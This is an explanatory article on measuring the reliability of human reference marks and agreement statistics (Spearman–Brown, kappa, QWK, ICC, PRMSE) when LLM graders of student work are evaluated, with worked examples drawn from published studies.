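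The errors in an average of k independent marks have variance σ²/k, so the reliability of the average is τ²/(τ² + σ²/k). The definition of r gives σ² = τ²(1 − r)/r. Substituting this and simplifying gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average of k marks = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies it to markers whose marks correlate at 0.65. The last column assumes that one marker typically misses the true score by 2 marks.

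| Markers | Reliability of the average | Typical error, in marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The second marker adds 0.14 to the reliability and the third only 0.06, although each costs about as much as the first.

The formula assumes that the markers are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If one marker is less reliable, a plain average may be worse than the better marker's mark alone, but only if the weaker marker's error variance is more than three times the better marker's. The independence assumption is easier to violate by accident.

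### What makes two marks independent?

Two marks are independent if neither marker has seen the other's mark or anything that hints at it, such as ticks, underlining, comments or a model's suggested mark. The markers also shouldn't discuss an answer until both have recorded a mark. In university moderation, the second marker often sees the first mark. A second marker who does can still catch slips, such as a missed page, but the agreement between the two marks becomes misleading.

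Suppose two markers would correlate at 0.65 if they worked blind, but the second marker sees the first mark and settles halfway between it and the mark they would have given on their own. The correlation rises to 0.91, and the Spearman–Brown formula would then give the average of the two marks a reliability of 0.95. Its real reliability is 0.75, slightly lower than the 0.79 from blind marking, because the first marker's error is now part of both marks.

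The dataset in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* contains 1,200 answers by second-year computer engineering students to questions about Linux commands. Three instructors marked them without seeing one another's marks. They used a rubric that the course had refined over several terms, with accepted solutions and fixed deductions for common mistakes. Their marks had a correlation of 0.949 and typically differed by only 0.028 of a mark on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25 marks.

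Answers like these are easier to mark consistently than essays, because a command usually either works or doesn't. The instructors gave 334 answers little or no credit and 521 nearly full marks. At a correlation of 0.949, the formula gives a reliability of 0.974 for two markers and 0.982 for three, so the third instructor added almost no reliability. Small differences in marking still mattered for the students, since one instructor's marks would have failed 39% of them and another's 45%.

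### When people only check a model's marks

At some universities, a model now marks first and a person checks the result. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. GPT-5.1 marks each handwritten answer five times, and the highest mark becomes the provisional one. An instructor sees the answer, all five marks and the model's reasons, then accepts or changes the provisional mark.

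Six experienced graders tested the system by marking answers with and without the model's help. Two graders separately marked the same 30 answers to each of six questions. The model's help cut marking time by about 23%, although with so few graders the true saving could be anywhere from 1% to 41%. It also reduced the median gap between two graders' marks, while the average gap stayed about the same. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues consider this consistent with anchoring, in which people stay close to a number they have already seen.

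The study was not designed to test for anchoring, and the model's reasons may instead have reminded graders of steps in the rubric that they would otherwise have overlooked. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing some graders the model's real mark, some a mark shifted by two points, and some no mark. If graders who saw the shifted mark gave marks that moved in the same direction, the cause would be anchoring.

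The marks that graders gave without help are better evidence about the model. The median gap between two graders was one point out of ten, the same as between a grader and the model. But about 3% of the model's marks differed from a grader's by much more than any two graders' marks differed from each other.

Marks that a model suggested and people only checked are a weak reference for testing that model. Suppose the model gives the wrong mark on 20% of answers, and the people checking correct half of these mistakes. The model will agree with the checked marks on 90% of answers, although it was right on only 80%. Another model that is also right on 80% of answers, but makes unrelated mistakes, will agree with the checked marks on only 72% to 74%. The first model scores higher because the checked marks still contain half of its mistakes.

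Any deliberate leniency also carries over into checked marks. Choosing the highest of five marks protects students from harsh errors, which is reasonable when all the tests together add at most one point to an exam grade out of 20. But if those marks were used as a reference, an accurate grader would look too strict. Checked marks are useful for returning work quickly, but a team that wants to use them as evidence should have other people mark a random sample blind.

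### Turning several marks into one

The Linux study compares its models with the "human consensus" but doesn't report how it combined the three instructors' marks. The method hardly matters here because the marks are so close together, but it matters much more for essays.

Suppose two markers give an essay 12 and 17 out of 20. A third marker, who hasn't seen those marks, gives it 16, and a senior examiner would rule that it deserves 15. Ahmadi (2019), in *A Study of Raters’ Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, gives the technical names for three of the rules in the table.

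| Rule | Calculation | Final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first two | (12 + 17)/2 | 14.5 |
| Average of all three ("parity") | (12 + 17 + 16)/3 | 15 |
| Senior ruling ("expert judgment") | the ruling replaces the other marks | 15 |
| Median | the middle one of 12, 16 and 17 | 16 |
| Closest pair ("tertium quid") | (16 + 17)/2 | 16.5 |
| Discussion | whatever the markers agree on | probably between 12 and 17 |

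If a grade requires at least 16, the essay earns it under the median or the closest pair, but not under either average or the senior ruling.

The closest-pair rule can be unstable. If the first two marks are 12 and 17 and the third marker gives 14, the closest pair is 12 and 14, and the final mark is 13. If the third marker gives 15, the closest pair is 15 and 17, and the final mark is 16. A one-mark change by the third marker therefore moves the final mark by three, whereas it would move the average of all three marks by only a third of a mark.

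The most accurate rule for settling disagreements depends on why markers disagree. Suppose three people mark every essay, and each person's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 marks. The average of all three will typically miss the true score by 1.2 marks, the median by 1.3 and the average of the closest pair by 1.6. The average of just two marks misses by 1.4, so adding a third mark and then discarding the outlier is less accurate than stopping at two. This is because two marks can be close together by luck, and the one further away still carries information.

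Discarding an outlier makes more sense when it comes from a blunder. If the marker who gave 12 missed the last page, that mark should not count. The median is a reasonable compromise for a team that expects both ordinary scatter and occasional blunders, because one extreme mark can't pull it far. Asking the marker what happened, and correcting the blunder before applying any rule, is better still.

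A common arrangement is to average the marks when they are close and ask a senior examiner to decide when they are not. This is practical, but some reference marks then estimate the true score while others are definitive marks. If the senior examiner is stricter than most markers, an LLM grader that applies the same standard throughout will look more generous on disputed essays than on the rest.

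### What happened when testing agencies tried these rules?

*The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability* (Johnson, Penny and Gordon, 2000) took four common rules for settling disagreements from a national survey of testing agencies and applied them to marks given with a trait rubric. Reliability was higher under some rules than others, and some rules appeared to inflate it artificially. The choice of rule could also change the percentage of papers that passed. According to Ahmadi's summary, reliability was highest when the agency averaged all three marks. A 2003 follow-up found that averaging and the closest-pair rule gave similar results, though reliability was slightly higher for averaging and estimates of validity were lower for the closest pair.

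*Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001), a study from Pennsylvania, shows how little adjudication can achieve. It used four essays from each of 1,719 students. Two teams of three people scored every essay from 1 to 4 on each of five traits, so Hill could apply a rule to each team's scores and see whether the two teams reached the same result.

Under the strictest rule, the third scorer stepped in whenever the first two disagreed on any trait, which happened on 79% of papers. The correlation between the teams' totals was 0.85 with or without adjudication. With adjudication, the average difference between the totals fell from 2.6 points to 2.5, and the share of papers that one team passed and the other failed fell from 14.0% to 13.3%.

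The closest-pair problem probably explains much of this. Hill noticed that adjudication made nearly every trait total an even number, which suggests that the rule kept two matching scores and discarded the third. Averaging all three scores on every paper would have raised the correlation to about 0.89, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. This would have taken only a little more work, since the third scorer already read 79% of the papers.

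Hill then tried rules aimed at the pass mark, which was 25 out of 40 for a paper and 75 out of 120 for a student's three papers combined. When a paper qualified under one of these rules, its two highest scores counted.

| When the third scorer was called in | Papers scored again | Students passed by one team and failed by the other |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 9% |
| One scorer passed a paper and the other failed it | 18% | 9% |
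| A paper's total was 21 to 24 | 15% | 8% |
| Either scorer put a paper just below the pass mark | 28% | 9% |
| The student's total for three papers was 71 to 74 | 7% | 8% |

The choice between these rules made very little difference. The teams disagreed about 150 students under the worst rule and about 146 under the best. Using three papers instead of one helped much more, since the teams had disagreed on 12% to 18% of single papers, depending on the rule.

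The rule for settling disagreements changed how many people failed. Both teams failed 33% of single papers if a pass required both scorers to agree, 26% if the third scorer decided split cases, and 18% if the two best scores counted on papers just below the pass mark. Counting the best two of three scores can only raise a total. This gives candidates the benefit of the doubt, but it would make reference marks too generous near the pass mark.

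### Does discussion help?

Settling disagreements by discussion is popular where trained markers are scarce, because it doesn't need a third person. But Sevgi-Sole and Ünaldı point out in *Rater Negotiation Scheme* that researchers have paid little attention to how markers negotiate.

Studies of discussion between markers have had mixed results. Ahmadi's summary includes one in which discussion barely improved precision, another in which discussed marks correlated better with experts' marks than averages did, and a third which concluded that discussion works as training but not as a way to settle marks. *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* analysed 524 scores from a university's English placement exam. Negotiation left each marker as severe or lenient as before, but greatly reduced their biases towards particular students and parts of the rubric. This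 is useful because averaging a marker's scores over many essays can reveal their severity, but a bias towards one student is much harder to find afterwards.

One risk of settling disagreements by discussion is that one marker dominates. Ahmadi (2020) studied three sessions in which five markers discussed their scores, and found that they did not participate equally. The dominant markers did not necessarily talk more or get others to change their scores. They also influenced how the group understood the criteria, so counting changed scores would not reliably detect their influence.

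In Ahmadi's 2019 study, five markers discussed every speech sample, including those on which they already agreed, and found they had sometimes given the same score for different reasons. A team that discusses only its disagreements would miss this, so it helps to discuss a few agreed answers too. Each marker should write down a mark and a reason before the meeting, and the most senior person should speak last. If the markers still disagree after considering each other's reasons, they should record the disagreement instead of forcing a consensus, since the rubric may allow both marks.

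### Which disagreements should trigger a review?

Most organisations review an answer only when its two marks differ by more than a set threshold, and that threshold largely determines the cost of reviewing. If each marker's errors have a standard deviation of 2 marks, about 60% of pairs of marks will differ by at least 2, 22% by at least 4 and 5% by at least 6.

A threshold on the gap between two marks may not pick out the answers that most need re-marking. When two markers' errors follow the same bell curve, the size of the gap doesn't predict how far their average is from the true score. Marks of 12 and 17 would be no more likely to have a bad average than marks of 14 and 15. In practice, a large gap is some evidence of a bad average, because some answers are harder to mark than others and markers sometimes blunder.

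No disagreement threshold will catch an error that both markers make. If they both miss the last page of an essay and give it 11 and 12, the marks are so close that nobody will review it. Wind and Walker make the same point in *A Model-Data-Fit-Informed Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments*.

Wind and Walker propose looking for odd patterns in the marks instead of gaps between markers. A statistical model predicts each student's marks from the student's ability, the markers' severity and the difficulty of each trait, and students whose marks fit the prediction badly get another marker. They tested this on 5,000 simulated students, some of whom had received odd marks because one marker reacted unusually to their work. After the usual procedure, with a threshold of 2 points and the closest pair of marks, 70% to 82% of these students still had marks that fitted badly. The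 new procedure reduced this to 1% or 2%. The test favours the new method, because the researchers generated the data with the same kind of model that they used to find the odd patterns. The method also needs many marks per student, which a set of a few hundred unrelated answers does not provide.

A simpler safeguard is to send the senior examiner some answers on which the markers agreed. Suppose the markers differ by more than the threshold on 66 of 300 answers. The team could mix those 66 with 30 chosen at random from the other 234, and hide all the earlier marks. The 30 extra answers let the team estimate how many of the 234 need changing. If the senior examiner would change three of the 30, a rough estimate is about 23 of the 234.

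Reviewing reference marks only when they differ from the LLM grader's marks biases the agreement rate upward. Some of the reviews will correct real mistakes, but they can only raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged, because nobody rechecks answers where the model and the reference share a mistake. A team that wants to use the model to find errors should also review a random sample of the answers on which the two agree.

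Reviewing only part of a collection can also make the marks uneven in quality. *The Quest for Consistency*, which Palermo wrote for an American scoring company, reports that state tests typically double-score 10% to 20% of written answers. If a supervisor then settles the disagreements, students in that group get a more careful mark than everyone else. Palermo recommends either double-scoring every answer and settling all disagreements, or using the second scores only to measure consistency. The first option is better for reference marks, at least for the answers used in testing, so that they all have references of the same quality.

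### Calculate agreement first, and keep the original marks

Researchers have to calculate agreement from the marks people gave before any discussion or adjudication. After a successful discussion, agreement is perfect by definition. Agreement calculated after applying the closest-pair rule is more misleading, because the rule leaves two separate marks that look like independent judgements.

Szafran (2017), in *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability*, found this mistake in a report by an American university. Two staff members scored each of 113 student papers from 0 to 4 on five traits. If their scores for a trait differed by more than a point, a third person scored it, and the university generally dropped the score furthest from the others. It then calculated reliability from the remaining scores. Szafran recalculated reliability from the two original scores.

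| Trait | Papers with a third score | Reliability as reported | Reliability of the original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience, context and purpose | 16% | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Content development | 11% | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Sources and evidence | 12% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Organisation and presentation | 16% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Syntax and mechanics | 12% | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Replacing scores on at most 16% of the papers raised agreement from almost none to a respectable level. Szafran then applied the same procedure to random numbers, and reliability averaged 0.64 over ten trials. The university's reported average of 0.67 was therefore only slightly higher than the procedure would produce from random scores.

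A second panel at the same university used the same rubric to score the same five traits on 132 other pieces of work. Its original scores had an average reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the first panel. Szafran's best explanation is that two outspoken members of the second panel started a productive discussion during training. The others may also have adopted those two people's standards, which would raise agreement whether or not the standards were good.

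Publishing the original marks alongside the settled one lets other people make these checks and look for an unusually severe marker. *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* (Gaudeau, 2025) lists five public collections of English essays marked for separate traits, four of which include at least some of the original marks.

If two experts give one essay 12 and 17 and another 14 and 15, averaging their marks gives both essays a reference mark of 14.5. An LLM grader that gives each essay 12 is 2.5 marks below the reference both times. The experts' separate marks show that the grader matched one expert on the first essay but was harsher than both on the second.

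## How is agreement between markers measured, and how much is enough?

Several statistics measure agreement between two markers, or between a marker and an LLM grader, and they can give very different results for similar marks. Suppose markers A and B both mark two sets of ten answers on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
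| First set, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| First set, B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second set, A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second set, B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In each set the markers agree on seven answers and differ by one mark on the other three.

| Statistic | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 70% |
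| Agreement within one mark | 100% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | −0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | −0.15 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | −0.12 |

### Simple agreement and correlation

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which both markers give the same mark. It doesn't account for the size of a disagreement, so 0 against 3 counts the same as 2 against 3, or for how often markers would agree by chance. Agreement within one mark allows for small differences, but on a short scale most marks are within one of each other. Someone who gave every answer in the first set a 2 without reading it would be within one mark of A on nine answers out of ten. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports both figures for an LLM grader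 but warns that they "do not establish agreement".

Correlation is the covariance of the two markers' marks divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the marks lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It ignores differences between the markers in average mark and spread. If essays are marked out of 20 and a grader gives each one two marks fewer than the human marker does, the correlation is still 1.

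### Kappa and QWK

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects exact agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first set, A gives one 0, three 1s, four 2s and two 3s, while B gives one 0, two 1s, five 2s and two 3s. If both gave marks at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 31% of answers. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.31)/0.69 = 0.57. Kappa still ignores the size of disagreements, so Cohen introduced a weighted version in 1968 (Banerjee, *Beyond kappa*, 1999).

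QWK is the weighted version that uses squared differences:

QWK = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

If markers A and B give answer i the marks aᵢ and bᵢ, the observed part is the average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)² over all answers. The chance part is the average of (aᵢ − bⱼ)² over every pairing of one of A's marks with one of B's, including marks for different answers. This equals A's variance plus B's variance plus the squared difference between their means.

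In both sets, A and B differ by one mark on three of the ten answers, so the observed disagreement is 0.3. The chance disagreement in the first set is 0.81 + 0.76 + 0.01 = 1.58, so QWK is 1 − 0.3/1.58 = 0.81. Nearly every mark in the second set is a 3, so the chance disagreement is only 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, and QWK is 1 − 0.3/0.26 = −0.15. Two people handing out marks at random in the second set's proportions would agree on 74% of answers, more than the 70% on which A and B agreed.

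The negative figure means that the marks contain no evidence that A and B can tell a 2 from a 3. It doesn't mean that they marked the second set more carelessly, since their differences are the same size as before. Ten answers with so little variety could hardly provide that evidence, and the figure is very unstable. If B's only 2 had gone to the ninth answer instead of the eighth, exact agreement would have been 90% and QWK 0.62.

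QWK has weaknesses too. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that its penalty is fixed and may not reflect what the rubric means. A two-mark gap always counts as much as four one-mark gaps, whether or not it crosses a grade boundary. QWK can also stay high when one marker is consistently harsher. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) treats QWK as roughly the correlation multiplied by a factor that is less than 1 when the markers' means or spreads differ. If the marks have a standard deviation of 3, the factor for the grader that takes two marks off every essay is 18/22, giving a QWK of 0.82.

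### The intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability. The simplest version for two markers is (V − W)/(V + W), where V is twice the variance of the answers' average marks and W is half the average squared difference between the markers. In the first set, V is 1.58 and W is 0.15, so the ICC is 0.83.

Some other versions of the ICC ignore a steady difference between markers, and some measure the reliability of the markers' average mark instead of a single mark. The average-mark version gives 0.91 for the first set, so readers learn very little from "an ICC of 0.91" unless the researcher names the version.

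Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all the marks pooled. It works with any number of markers and with missing marks, which is useful when different people mark different answers. The researcher has to choose how to measure disagreement, and the table uses squared differences. Alpha does not depend on who gave which mark, so it cannot show which marker is harsher.

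When disagreement is measured by squared differences and there are many answers, QWK, the ICC and alpha usually come out close together, so a paper that reports all three is not providing three separate pieces of evidence.

### Where the labels and thresholds come from

Many papers describe their results with labels from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

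| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch chose their labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They had no evidence about exams, and they called the divisions between the labels "clearly arbitrary". The label also depends on the statistic used. In the first set of ten answers, agreement is "moderate" by Cohen's kappa and "almost perfect" by QWK.

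Automated marking has its own thresholds, from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012 for automated scoring used alongside human scoring in high-stakes tests. It has three main numerical criteria:

- QWK or correlation between the automated and human marks is at least 0.70.
- That figure is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers.
- The standardised mean difference is under 0.15. This is the gap between the average automated mark and the average human mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks.

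The third criterion detects errors that the first can miss. The grader that takes two marks off every essay passes the first with a QWK of 0.82, but its standardised mean difference is 2/3 = 0.67, more than four times the limit.

The second criterion is weak by itself, because it is easiest to meet when people mark badly. On the Durham physics essays, where two markers' rankings had an average correlation of 0.05, a grader that gave random marks would meet it. Researchers can also accidentally make the comparison unfair by comparing the model with an average of several markers but each marker only with other individual markers, since an average is steadier than a single mark. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) includes a fairer comparison that treats the model as one more marker and averages its agreement with each person.

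*Judge's Verdict* (2025) replaces the fixed limit with a range. A model counts as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80. The range widens as the human judges' results vary more, so this test, too, becomes easier to pass.

### Does the reasoning behind 0.70 hold up?

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain the 0.70 threshold as the point where automated scoring accounts for roughly half of the variance in marks and error accounts for the rest. Squaring 0.70 to get 0.49 is correct for a correlation, but the square of a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is not generally a share of variance.

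A grader whose marks correlate with the human marks at 0.70 explains about half their variance, but this reduces the typical error by less than 30%. If essay marks have a standard deviation of 3, giving every essay the average mark will typically miss the human mark by 3. The best prediction from the grader's marks will typically miss by 3 × √0.51 = 2.1. If the marks follow a bell curve, the pass mark is in the middle, and the grader has the same average and spread as the human marker, the two will disagree on pass or fail for 25% of pupils.

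Some of that disagreement is the marker's own error, and two people may do no better. But sharing half the variance with a marker doesn't in itself make a grader acceptable. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of threshold for kappa "rather arbitrary". They used the Landis and Koch ranges instead, partly because their questions were for low-stakes use, but those ranges are arbitrary too. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) more sensibly uses 0.70 as a point of reference but not as a universal threshold.

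### Why no threshold suits every task

**The length of the scale** changes agreement statistics even when the markers' judgements stay the same. Suppose two markers' essay marks out of 20 have equal averages, a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.80. The markers give exactly the same mark to about 21% of essays, and QWK is 0.80. Converting those marks to pass or fail, with the pass mark in the middle, raises exact agreement to 80% but lowers kappa to 0.59. A threshold for either statistic would therefore have to change with the scale.

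How closely human markers agree depends on the **subject and task**. Uto finds a QWK of only about 0.50 between two human markers on the six aspects of language in the ELLIPSE essays, so a trained marker would not qualify to replace a colleague under the 0.70 test. Human agreement also doesn't predict how well a model will do. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) analysed 890 QWK results for LLMs marking short answers and found that a task's difficulty for human experts had no statistical effect on those results. Some of the easiest tasks for people were among the hardest for the models.

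The stakes determine which errors matter. A teacher using a model to decide which topic to revise can tolerate scattered errors, because they partly cancel across a class. An exam board deciding who passes needs to know how many pupils near the boundary would get a different result, which no overall agreement statistic measures.

**Adding marks into a total** partly cancels random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose an exam has ten questions, the marks on each have a standard deviation of 1, and marks on different questions correlate at 0.4. If a grader's QWK is 0.70 on every question and its errors are unrelated across questions, its QWK for the total is about 0.93. But if the grader is also 0.14 of a mark too generous on every question, its standardised mean difference is within the 0.15 limit on each question but not on the total. There it is 1.4 marks too generous and the standard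 deviation is 6.8, so the standardised mean difference is 0.21.

Casabianca and colleagues tested this with real data from 11,532 pupils who took an English language test. They made the automated marks for one writing question worse in various ways, then checked how many pupils would still get the same performance level as with human marks.

| Automated marks for the question | QWK | Same level, full test (32 questions) | Same level, short test (16 questions) |
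|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Some random error added | 0.74 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| More random error added | 0.57 | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Made too generous | 0.78 | 99.1% | 92.2% |

Even marks with a QWK of 0.57 changed few results on the full test, where the question was worth less than 5% of the total, but they changed one in ten on the short test. The generous marks had a higher QWK than the marks with some random error, yet they changed more than twice as many levels on the short test, probably because the extra marks moved a large group of pupils over the same boundary. The experiment altered the marks on only one question, and a model that marked the whole paper could change more results at the same QWK.

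### What should researchers report?

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) values from 0.00 to 0.97, many of them below 0.70. The studies mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the values are a poor guide to current models. They are also hard to compare, because some researchers reported only their best result while others gave an average or a range.

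Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, offer a checklist to make such results comparable. It deals mainly with yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an answer earns a particular point in a rubric. Its eleven recommendations amount to this:

- Say what kind of judgement the model makes before choosing a statistic. For marks on a scale, use a weighted kappa or another statistic that takes account of their order.
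- For yes-or-no judgements, report only one of Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, phi and the Matthews coefficient, because all five are then the same number.
- Report exact agreement together with Cohen's kappa.
- Publish the counts of each combination of human and model decisions, or at least the model's precision (how many of the points it awarded were deserved) and recall (how many deserved points it awarded).
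- If every answer earns a point, or none does, give the counts and mark the statistic as not applicable.
- Say what happened to ties, invalid outputs and answers that the model declined to judge, and how common they were. If the analysis leaves them out, state the share of answers that remain.
- Where there are three or more categories, state how heavily each kind of disagreement counts.
- Say whether the figure pools all the decisions or averages the results for separate criteria.
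- For a panel of models, report one measure of their agreement with each other, and each model's own counts.

Rao and Callison-Burch show why exact agreement should be reported with a second measure, such as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose a human marker awards a point to 10 of 100 answers, and a model awards it to five of those and no others. The model agrees with the marker on 95% of answers, and its kappa is 0.64. A model that never awarded the point would still agree on 90%, but its kappa would be 0.

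The counts of wrongly refused and wrongly awarded points matter because exact agreement, kappa and the correlations don't show whether a grader is strict or lenient. A model that wrongly refuses 20 points and wrongly awards five gets the same values on all of these statistics as one that wrongly refuses five and wrongly awards 20. For numerical marks, the average difference, with its plus or minus sign, shows whether the grader is strict or lenient.

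Pooling answers from different questions can be just as misleading. If the two sets of ten answers came from two questions on the same paper, the average QWK would be 0.33, but pooling all twenty answers would give 0.80. The pooled figure is high largely because both markers gave higher marks on the second question, and it hides their failure to agree on which answers to that question were weaker. An exam board should therefore calculate agreement for each question as well as for the total. Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole pieces of work, because decisions about the same piece tend to go wrong together, and treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

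## How do errors in the reference marks change the verdict on a model?

A correlation of 0.65 between an LLM grader and a human marker could come from a poor grader or from a careless marker. Statistics like correlation and QWK cannot separate the two, because they treat the human mark as exact. If some of the answers have a second, independent mark, a researcher can estimate how well the grader would do against marks without random error.

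### How marker error lowers agreement

Let T be an answer's true score, the average mark that all qualified markers would give it. This is only one way to define a correct mark, but it is the one that fits the mathematics of random error. One marker's mark is H = T + E, where E is that marker's error, and the LLM grader's mark is M. Suppose E is unrelated to both T and M.

1. The covariance of M and H is then the same as the covariance of M and T, because E adds nothing to it.
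2. The human marks are more spread out than the true scores. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance of H that comes from T, so SD(H) = SD(T)/√r.
3. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so Cor(M, H) = Cor(M, T) × √r.

The correlation between two independent markers is an estimate of r, which gives a formula that researchers can use:

Cor(M, H) = Cor(M, T) × √Cor(H₁, H₂)

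Errors in the reference marks lower a grader's correlation with them, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose a grader's marks correlate with the true scores at 0.85, and an exam board requires a correlation of at least 0.70 with a human marker. If two human markers correlate with each other at 0.60, the grader's correlation with either of them will be 0.85 × √0.60 = 0.66, and it fails. If they correlate at 0.80, the same grader gets 0.76 and passes.

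If two markers' scores have a correlation of r, even a perfect grader, with Cor(M, T) = 1, would be expected to reach a correlation of only √r with one of them. When r is below 0.49, no grader can be expected to reach 0.70. On the ELLIPSE essays, where human markers' QWK is about 0.50, even a perfect grader would only just pass a 0.70 threshold.

The formula also works when the reference is an average of several marks. In that case, r is the reliability of the average, which can be calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

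### The same grader with good and bad markers

Nobody can observe true scores in real exams, so Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated them in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*. They generated true scores from 1 to 6 for 10,000 answers, matching the average and spread of a real large-scale test. They then added random errors to these scores to simulate marks from 200 markers, in four groups of 50. The average correlation between two markers' marks ranged from 0.40 in the least consistent group to 0.80 in the most consistent. They simulated 25 automated graders in a similar way, with accuracy ranging from very poor to almost perfect.

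One of the better graders gave marks that had a correlation of 0.91 with the true scores. The same marks had a correlation of 0.69 with the average of two markers from the least consistent group, and 0.86 with the average of two from the most consistent group. The attenuation formula gives the same two figures and also applies to the groups in between.

| Correlation between two markers | Grader's correlation with their average | Grader's lead over human agreement |
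|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Researchers often try to allow for poor marking by comparing the grader's agreement with human agreement, as in the last column, but this doesn't solve the problem. In the simulation, the same grader's agreement exceeded human agreement by between 0.05 and 0.30, and the gap was largest where the markers were worst.

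The comparison can even rank graders in the wrong order. When Loukina and colleagues tested different graders against different pairs of markers, some almost perfect graders ranked below some of medium accuracy. By the formula, a medium grader, whose scores correlate at 0.86 with the true scores, correlates at 0.65 with the average of two markers who correlate at 0.40 with each other. That puts the grader 0.25 above the markers. An almost perfect grader correlates at 0.94 with the average of two markers who correlate at 0.80 with each other, so its lead is only 0.14.

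Loukina and colleagues ask whether a grader that exceeds a correlation of 0.4 between human markers on one set of answers is better than a grader that falls just short of 0.9 on another. Suppose the graders' correlations with a single marker are 0.45 and 0.88. Dividing each by the square root of the human correlation for its set gives 0.71 and 0.93, so the second grader is much better, even though it fell short of human agreement.

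Averaging marks from more markers also removes the distortion, but few exam boards could afford enough of them. In the simulation, stable results required at least ten extra marks per answer, and more where the markers were inconsistent.

### Estimating the error against the true score

The corrected correlation still ignores whether a grader is too harsh or spreads its marks too widely. PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, takes account of both. It compares the grader with somebody who gives every answer the average mark:

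PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / Var(T)

A perfect grader has a PRMSE of 1. A grader that does no better than giving everyone the average has a PRMSE of 0, and a worse one has a negative PRMSE.

The true scores are unknown, but a researcher can estimate both parts of the fraction if some answers have two independent marks:

- Half the average squared difference between the two markers is an estimate of σ², the variance of one marker's error.
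- The variance of the human marks is Var(T) + σ². Subtracting σ² leaves Var(T).
- The grader's difference from a human mark is M − H = (M − T) − E. The average squared difference is therefore the grader's own squared error plus σ², and subtracting σ² leaves the grader's part.

Suppose two people mark a large set of essays out of 20. Each person's marks have a variance of 9, and the average squared difference between their marks is 6. Marker error therefore has a variance of 3, and the true scores have a variance of 9 − 3 = 6. The grader's average squared difference from a single human mark is 4.5, of which 3 is the marker's error and 1.5 is the grader's. Its PRMSE is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. Without correcting for marker error, the figure would be 1 − 4.5/9 = 0.50, and the grader would appear to predict only half of the variation in marks.

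In this example, a human marker's average squared error is 3, twice the grader's. One human marker's marks would have a PRMSE of 0.50, and the grader is as accurate as the average of two human markers' marks.

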